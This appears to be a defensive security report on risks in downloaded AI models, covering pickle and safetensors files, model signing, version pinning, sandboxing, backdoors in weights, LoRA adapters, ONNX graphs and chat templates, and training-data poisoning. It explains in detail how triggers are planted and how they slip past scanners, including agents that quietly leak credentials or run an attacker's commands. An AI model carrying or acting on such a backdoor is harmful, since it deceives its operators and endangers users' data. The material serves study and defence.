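Ohayon and colleagues also point out that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so if an attacker has tampered with the library, PickleBall may put the attacker's functions on the permitted list. This is true, but Pellow has to run that library to use the model, and a tampered library can do harm without a malicious pickle. Their complaint about upkeep is stronger, because someone must regenerate the lists after each library update, and the PickleBall team had to edit the source code of five of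 the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work. They also say that PickleBall needs verified harmless models to make its lists. This seems to be a mistake, because PickleBall makes the lists from source code, and its developers used harmless models only to test the result. Their speed comparison is also misleading, because it adds 14 seconds per file to PickleBall's time for a step that happens once per library.

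### How safetensors removes the function call

The safetensors format avoids the problem of judging function calls because a file has no way to request one. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, which documents the format, a file has three parts:

- The first 8 bytes give the length of the header as a whole number, with the lowest byte first.
- The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. For each array of numbers it gives a name, the type of number, the array's shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
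- The rest of the file is a buffer, which holds the raw numbers.

Suppose Pellow stores an array called "t" with two temperatures, 18 and 22, as 16-bit numbers. Each takes up 2 bytes, so the buffer has 4 bytes. The header is

`{"t":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]}}`

which is 54 characters long. The whole file has 8 + 54 + 4 = 66 bytes:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
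| 0–7 | 36 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header has 54 bytes (36 in hexadecimal) |
| 8–61 | The text above | "t" has two 16-bit numbers, from position 0 of the buffer up to but not including position 4 |
| 62–65 | 80 4C 80 4D | 18 and 22 |

To load this file, a program reads the length, parses the header, and copies 4 bytes into an array. A real model has more and larger arrays, but the steps are the same. Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions for the reader to carry out, and none of these steps looks up a function by name or calls one that the file has chosen. The type "F16" only selects from a fixed set of number formats. A header may also contain free-form notes, but these must be text, so if an attacker wrote the name of a dangerous function there, the program would only read it as text.

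Software that reads safetensors files can still have bugs, such as the memory errors that affected GGUF parsers, but several rules make them less likely. The standard safetensors library rejects headers larger than 100 MB, and arrays must fill the whole buffer without overlapping. Because there are no gaps, an attacker can't easily hide a second file inside or build a file that is also valid in another format. Hugging Face acknowledges that some parsers may not enforce the ban on duplicate names in the header, and that the library doesn't check the values in the arrays, which may include infinity or "not a number".

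### What safetensors leaves exposed

The safetensors format protects only the files that use it, and a repository usually contains others. These may include an old pickle copy of the weights and `training_args.bin`, a pickle file in which the Transformers library saves training settings, as Ohayon and colleagues note. *PickleBall* reports such files alongside fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose original developers had released the weights as safetensors. Scripts can also carry malicious code, as they did in the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

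Configuration files can be dangerous if they control what a library loads next. Liu and colleagues found that a setting in a NeMo model could make the library open another file with Joblib, which uses pickle. NVIDIA fixed this but postponed work on a similar path through PyTorch, telling the researchers that it could not close that path "without rendering the application unusable".

Converting a pickle file to safetensors is itself risky, because the converter has to open the pickle to copy the weights, and hostile code may run when it does. A public conversion service may also have permission to propose changes to other people's repositories. An attacker who took over such a service could send out altered weights under its name in valid safetensors files. Even a faithful conversion leaves any backdoor in the weights intact.

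Pellow's practical rule is to download only the safetensors weights and the few text files the model needs. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone should convert it to safetensors in an isolated environment.

### Signing the whole model

Safetensors can't show whether a file came from the expected publisher, but a signature can. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It treats the model as one unit, so a signature can cover the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights. The process has four steps:

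1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It writes the hashes into a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

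If someone changed the 22 in the example file to 23, the file's hash would no longer match the manifest. If they also updated the hash in the manifest, the signature would no longer match the manifest. To get past both checks, they would need the publisher's private key or would have to change the file before the publisher signed the manifest.

The specification also supports Sigstore, an open-source signing system that lets publishers sign with an online identity instead of managing a long-lived key. To check such a signature, users specify the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Sigstore records each signature in a public log whose entries cannot be deleted. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make, which could be the first sign that someone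 has stolen their identity.

None of these steps examines what the model does. An attacker can sign a malicious pickle file with their own key, and the file will pass verification because every hash matches and the signature is valid for that key.

The check is useful only if Pellow knows in advance whose signature to expect. If an engineer copies the expected identity from the model's download page, an attacker who controls the page can supply their own. Pellow should get the identity from somewhere else, such as the publisher's official website, and store it with its other security settings.

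Users also need signatures to check. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

### Pinning a version

Programs often fetch a model from Hugging Face by the names of its author and repository. Whoever controls the author's name can change what the program receives. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can register the name, recreate the old repository and put a malicious model in it. Any program that still requests the model by name then downloads the attacker's version. Accounts transferred to a new name can be open to the same attack, SecurityWeek reports.

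OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers used the attack successfully against Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, gaining access to underlying cloud infrastructure. It also reports that thousands of open-source repositories remained vulnerable. Unit 42 informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but considers any organisation that fetches models by name alone still at risk.

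Pellow can prevent this substitution by pinning, which means having the program request a particular commit, or saved state of the repository, instead of the latest version. Each commit has an identifier computed from its contents, so a new repository under the old name won't contain the requested commit, and the download will fail. Pellow can also record the hash of each file it has approved and check it before every load. OODA Loop reports advice to keep a copy in trusted storage as well, so that the assistant still works if the original disappears.

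Pinning also defends against rug pulls. A user who had pinned a clean version of a model would not have received a chat template that the attackers changed later. But pinning ensures only that the files haven't changed. If the approved version was already malicious, Pellow will load it every time. Pinning also delays fixes until someone reviews and approves a newer version.

### Loading a model in isolation

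Any of these controls can fail, so it makes sense to limit what hostile code could do if it ran. JFrog recommends a sandbox as an extra layer, though it reports no test of one. Using a sandbox means opening an untrusted model in a separate process or virtual machine with as few permissions as possible.

For Pellow, the loading process should have no network connection, no passwords or cloud keys, and no access to customer records. It should be able to read the model but not change the stored copy. A reverse shell then could not connect to the attacker, and code that collected environment variables would find no keys and could not send out what it found. Malicious code could still use up memory or processor time, and an attacker with a second exploit might break out of the sandbox. A virtual machine protects against such an escape better than a container does, because containers share the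 host's operating-system kernel.

If Pellow uses the sandbox to convert a pickle, the output should be a safetensors file, because a pickled object could carry hostile code back to the main server. The engineers should then delete the sandbox so that nothing left in it can affect the next model.

The original file may still be unsafe to open elsewhere even if it shows no malicious behavior in a sandbox, because hostile code can check for a network connection and do nothing without one. Pellow should use the sandbox to contain the file, not to judge whether it is safe.

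The assistant can keep much of this protection after launch. The process that runs the model only needs to receive and return text, while a separate program holds the credentials, searches the help documents and sends e-mail. Code hidden in the model file would then run in a process with little to steal. However, the model's output can still influence what the other program does.

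## Can a model be harmful when its file runs no hostile code?

A model can pass every malware check and still do what an attacker wants, because those checks look for hostile code and the harm may come from what the model computes. Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model file from a backdoor the model has learned. Pellow could load a backdoored model from a safetensors file inside a sandbox, and nothing unusual would happen until a customer's message contained the trigger.

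An attacker can hide harmful behaviour in the weights, in the sequence of calculations that some formats store with them, or in the chat template.

### Backdoors in weights and adapters

Attackers usually put a backdoor in a model's weights by fine-tuning it on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that contain a trigger and end with the answer the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both. Here the attacker trains and publishes the model, but tampering with another company's training data can have the same result. Verma and Patel point out in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that the malicious logic does not appear as text or functions, so a scanner has nothing to match.

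An agent's hidden behaviour can be an action. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents fine-tuned to leak data through their tools when a request contained certain ordinary words. Combinations of two or three words set off the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, while at most 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary requests set it off by accident. Scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing benchmark results would have seen almost no difference.

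Attackers don't have to distribute a whole model. Most shared adapters use a method called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of an adapter for Llama 2 7B as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model.

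A common objection to research on backdoors is that nobody has a reason to download a stranger's model when Meta and others offer tested ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, answer that people will try a stranger's adapter if it makes their model better at something. They trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then merged it with useful adapters by adding the numbers together, which needed no further training for each new task. The simplest way of merging kept the backdoor working only 55% of the time on one set of tasks. Restricting the backdoor to the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, worked much better:

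| Base model and task | Score with the useful adapter alone | Score after merging | Backdoor success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, common-sense questions | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |

The merged adapters for question answering would still attract users, since Llama without an adapter scored only 70.4% on the common-sense questions. The programming adapter lost a fifth of its score, which a careful user might notice. A hub could also flag adapters that change an unusual combination of layers, but the researchers built a variant that changes a common combination and worked about as well on Llama.

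Adapters for image generators have the same weakness. *When LoRA Betrays* reports a 99.8% success rate for an adapter that produces a chosen picture when the prompt contains a trigger word.

### Extra branches in the computation graph

A model needs instructions for combining its weights. With safetensors, the library that loads the file supplies those instructions, but an ONNX file includes them as a computation graph. Each node in the graph is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, that passes its result to the next node. An attacker can add nodes that change the model's answer.

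In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a branch to the computational graphs of two small language models that often stops the models from refusing harmful prompts when a secret phrase is present. To build it, they recorded the models' internal values for 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones that the models refused. The difference between the two averages is a direction in those values that is closely tied to refusing. The branch uses this direction to alter the values when it detects the phrase, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

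On a standard set of harmful requests, the unmodified models complied with none. When the prompt included the phrase, the modified Phi-3 mini complied with 62% and the modified Llama 3.2 3B with 70%. The extra nodes added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response. This backdoor helps whoever sends the prompt, so the danger for Pellow would be a customer who knew the phrase. An attacker could use the same technique for other behaviour, and earlier work had made Phi-3 mini output a fixed sentence.

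A hash or signature over the complete ONNX file would expose a change made after the file's release. Schulz and colleagues argue that traditional checksums are ineffective here because the learned weights stay the same, but that is true only of a checksum that covers the weights alone.

### Altered chat templates

A chat template runs on every request, after the customer writes a message and before the model reads it. An attacker could choose the phrase "please answer precisely" as a trigger, and a customer might happen to include it when asking Pellow's assistant how long a thermostat battery lasts.

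| Stage | Clean template | Altered template |
|---|---|---|
| The software passes in the conversation | Starts formatting it | First checks whether the latest user message contains the trigger |
| Standing instructions | Writes Pellow's instructions, with a marker showing their role | Writes the attacker's instruction in the same role, then Pellow's |
| Customer's message | Copies it after a marker that opens the user's turn | Does the same |
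| Model's turn | Adds a marker that tells the model to begin | Does the same |
| Answer | The model follows Pellow's instructions | The model may follow the attacker's instruction as well |

If *m* is the conversation, *T*(*m*) the text that the clean template produces, τ the trigger and π the attacker's instruction, the altered template *T*′ gives

*T*′(*m*) = π followed by *T*(*m*), if the latest user message contains τ
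*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

Both templates give the model the same text unless the trigger appears, so its answers to messages without the trigger can't reveal the change. When the trigger does appear, neither the customer nor Pellow sees the extra instruction unless someone logs the final text. A filter that inspects the customer's message won't catch the instruction, because that message contains only a polite request.

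The sandbox that fixed the flaw in llama-cpp-python doesn't stop a chat template from checking for a phrase and inserting text, because both are ordinary template functions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on GGUF versions of 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

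| Test | Trigger | Result without the attack | Result with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, share answered correctly | "please answer precisely" | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Visible link to the attacker's address | "include references if relevant" | 0% | 90% |
| Link hidden in an HTML comment | the same | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded link | the same | 0% | 67% |

On the factual questions, adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both present, accuracy varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B got almost everything wrong, while Qwen3 4B still answered 67.6% correctly. The wrong answers sounded plausible. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions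 better tend to be easier to attack in this way, but did not establish that one causes the other.

They also tested three models as agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attacker's goal was reached in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral 8B and 19% with Qwen3 8B, against at most 0.8% without the trigger. On a second benchmark, Mistral's rate was 83%. Putting delimiters around untrusted text lowered that only to 79%. A stronger defensive instruction lowered it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. These defences target text that arrives through tools or documents, but the template inserts its instruction elsewhere.

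Fogel's team uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and published a screenshot of one whose completed security scan showed no warning. In June 2025, Hugging Face told the team that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. Malspark later found altered templates in public repositories, which shows that the risk extends beyond experiments.

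### Comparing a model with a trusted original

Comparison works well for chat templates because they are short and readable. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and shows how it differs from another file's. An inserted block is easy to see, but so is every legitimate customisation, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate. They also describe a scanner that would look for the typical structure of a template backdoor. It would have caught the two altered files they considered, but an attacker who expected it could disguise that structure.

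Pellow's simpler option is to ignore the template in the downloaded file and load the one from the model's original developer. Hubs could also review templates centrally. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to read the unfamiliar ones.

The comparison also works for computation graphs if a trusted copy exists. It is little help in checking weights that someone has fine-tuned or compressed, because those steps legitimately change many of the numbers. A different hash would only confirm that the weights had changed, which Pellow already knew.

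### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the patterns typical of a trigger in the model's attention and output. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it doesn't work on proprietary models.

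*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). For models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six cases.

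The scanner relies on the model having memorised the training examples that an attacker used to plant the backdoor. If the backdoor is in a template, the scanner won't find it in the weights. Memorisation can also be an unreliable sign of backdoors that are in the weights. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

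A search for a backdoor may not need the exact trigger, however. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one could also set off the backdoors it tested. Some backdoors, though, respond only to an exact string.

### Inspecting internal activations

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid relying on memorised examples. Their method compares activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce while processing text:

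1. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one.
3. The defender runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those where they disagree most.

For a prompt *x*, one measure of disagreement adds up the difference in direction between the copy's activations *r* and the suspect's activations *s* over all layers *l*:

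D(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *s*ₗ(*x*)))

In one test, the backdoor's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though none of its prompts expressed the obsession. That ranking would have given a strong hint to an auditor who didn't know the trigger. Across eight backdoored models, prompts that contained the trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary ones.

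The method ranks groups for a person to investigate, without determining whether the model is harmful, and the study doesn't report how often it would wrongly flag clean models. An auditor who examined the top 5% would have about 26 groups to read even if the model were harmless. The researchers had placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the test easier. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method is little help in finding an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics to act as hints.

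Haselhorst's team also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This training weakened the Harry Potter backdoor, which then worked in only 13% to 48% of the cases where it should have. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the telltale group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. An attacker who needed only occasional success might accept that lower rate.

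Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, can also detect when a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. This figure comes from controlled models and doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the defender sets the threshold. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that internal features can separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour, so switching off the feature that revealed a backdoor may not disable the backdoor.

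### Why behavioural tests miss unknown triggers

If a share *p* of test prompts would set off a backdoor, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one customer message in 100,000 contains the trigger, and Pellow tests 5,000 typical messages. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A more common phrase would reach more victims but would also be more likely to turn up in testing. Even if the trigger turns up, the tester has to recognise the bad answer, which is hard when it is a plausible mistake about Tesla's father.

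Adding random phrases to the tests doesn't help much, because a trigger need not be a phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style as triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was spread over a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models triggered by something as ordinary as the current year can pass standard safety evaluations.

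*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack called SilentCall, in which an agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. It then adds a tool call that sends out credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, without mentioning it in the answer. Tests run before that year would not reveal the attack unless the tester changed the date. Monitoring the agent's tool calls for harmful actions can catch it even when the trigger is unknown.

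Some published tests of behavioural detectors avoid the difficulty of finding the trigger by supplying it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses from a single model to five prompts, and half of the responses were generated with the known trigger. Such a test can show whether a detector picks up changed answers, but not whether testing would produce any changed answers if the trigger were unknown.

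Once Pellow finds a backdoor, the repair depends on where it is. Replacing an altered template or graph with a clean copy removes the backdoor. If the backdoor is in the weights, ordinary safety training does not reliably remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a more specialised form of training helped in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. Pellow can unload a malicious adapter that it kept separate, but if the engineers merged the adapter into the base model, they need to go back to a clean copy of the weights.

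## How does poisoned training data change a model?

Pellow can download a clean model and still end up with a backdoored one. If someone has tampered with the 20,000 support conversations it bought, its own training run will put the behaviour the attacker chose into the model's weights.

### From examples to weights

Training works through the data in small batches. For each batch, the program measures how far the model's output is from the answer in the data (the loss, *L*), then moves every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

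*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The program treats a poisoned example like any other, and each one makes the attacker's answer a little more likely when the trigger is present.

A toy model with one adjustable weight shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose the chance of giving the attacker's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where the score *s* is −4 + *wt*. The value of *t* is 1 if the message contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. At first *w* is 0. With a learning rate of 1, each poisoned example adds 1 minus the current probability to *w*:

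| Poisoned examples so far | Score with the trigger | Chance of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 2% |
| 1 | −3.02 | 5% |
| 2 | −2.06 | 11% |
| 3 | −1.18 | 24% |
| 4 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 55% |

In a clean example *t* is 0, so the step for *w* is also 0, and any number of clean examples would leave the backdoor unchanged. A real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so clean training does change the weights that the backdoor relies on. But clean text seldom contains a rare trigger, so little of it directly counteracts the backdoor.

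Deleting the poisoned file after training doesn't undo these steps. The weights hold only the sum of all the steps, and each step depended on the weights at that moment, so nobody can simply subtract the bad ones.

### Who can write to the data

Developers train a language model in stages, and different people supply the material for each:

| Material | What the model learns from it | Who can tamper with it |
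|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | To predict the next piece of text | Anyone who can post on, edit or take over a web page that ends up in the corpus |
| Fine-tuning examples | To imitate sample answers | The vendor, its contractors, and anyone who can edit the files after delivery |
| Labels | To assign items to categories | The annotators and whoever manages their work |
| Preference ratings | To favour answers that people rated higher | The raters, including users if the company collects their votes |

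An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels in the training data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes planting one in image classifiers by relabelling genuine pictures that fitted a hidden rule. With preference ratings, the attacker marks the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which this worked.

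### Routes into web-scale datasets

For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses. Many image collections work this way because copying the pictures would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. If a domain has since expired, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

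At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. $1,000 would have bought from a few hundredths of a percent of some datasets to over half a percent of others (the paper's text and its table give slightly different figures). COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because compiling it had taken almost a year and some domains had expired by then.

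The team bought a few expired domains to see who still requested the pictures, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The team also searched two datasets and found no signs that someone had already used the attack.

Frontrunning, the other route, targets snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic copies of the site. Copying of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini's team could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from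 the site an hour later. The team estimated that an attacker could have got edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team made no edits themselves, and bans and limits on editing would have lowered these figures.

Carlini and colleagues reported in a later revision of their paper that six of the datasets had begun publishing a hash for each image. They also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem, though the revision does not report any change to the schedule.

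Wikipedia is also a small target. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comment sections instead, which let an attacker add text to pages all over the web. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a recent web crawl, simulated planting text there, and ran the pages through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

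0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). Graf's team posted nothing on real sites, so these figures don't include the effect of spam protection, which might block the comments.

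### The fixed-count experiment

The figure of 250 comes from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled a set percentage of the training data. Even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so attacks seemed to become harder as models grew.

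The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data and trained three models for each combination of size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

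Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

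The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 1,680 each. Their share of the corpus shrinks as the corpus grows:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
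| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The last column uses 0.1%, the share from an earlier experiment. At that share, an attacker would have to write about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest, but in this study 250 documents worked for both. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.000003%, though this study's largest corpus was far smaller.

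Souly's team found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. It also appeared in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch language in more than 80% of triggered cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total. A formula fitted to these runs relates the success rate (ASR) to the number of poisoned examples β and the size of the dataset *n*:

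ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is 100 times larger. The formula is less reliable for the total number needed. For *n* = 1,000 it predicts 80% success with about 32 examples, fewer than the experiments needed, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could produce another equation. The learning rate made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. Lowering it raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

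The study did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters, complex behaviour such as misusing tools, or whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the full training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

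### Does the result hold for other behaviour?

An attacker may want a model to repeat falsehoods to everyone, with no trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, which made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. That share is hard to compare with a fixed count because the number of tokens depends on the size of the corpus. It would be 2.6 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion, six times as many as Souly's team used, but only 120,000 in a corpus of 12 billion. Such errors could also spread, because clinical researchers often build on shared pre-trained models, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes.

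In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of the questions the fixed-count study left open. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of three sizes on it, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

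The backdoor survived the clean training. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since an average success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. The largest model's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

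This experiment used far more poison than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the corpus is 100 million tokens. The team also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the fixed-count study. At that level, they report only that the attack's success rate stayed above zero. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as a corpus grows.

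Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted text favouring one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, again as 0.1% of the training tokens. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the preference for the chosen brand by about 19 percentage points in models of every size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because a brand preference affects ordinary answers, which clean examples can correct, whereas a backdoor stays dormant unless its trigger appears.

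*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in fine-tuning too, but the number needed was much higher. The study tested the date-triggered credential theft described earlier, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately over 161 runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and did so often only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data affected how easy the attack was to notice, because the agent usually began leaking credentials without the trigger too when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

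General damage to a model does depend on the share of its training data that is corrupt. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of their training data was corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depended on the model and the length of training. Adding clean data therefore reduces the damage from random corruption, but it offers much less protection against a planted trigger.

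Pellow can't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit, because the number needed to poison a model depends on the training settings and on the behaviour and trigger the attacker chooses.

### Keeping poisoned data out

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed them before the attack and the downloader checks them. Downloaders often skip this check. For each of two older datasets that came with hashes, Carlini's team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them. Strict checking also discards harmless material. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. The others might just have been resized or recompressed.

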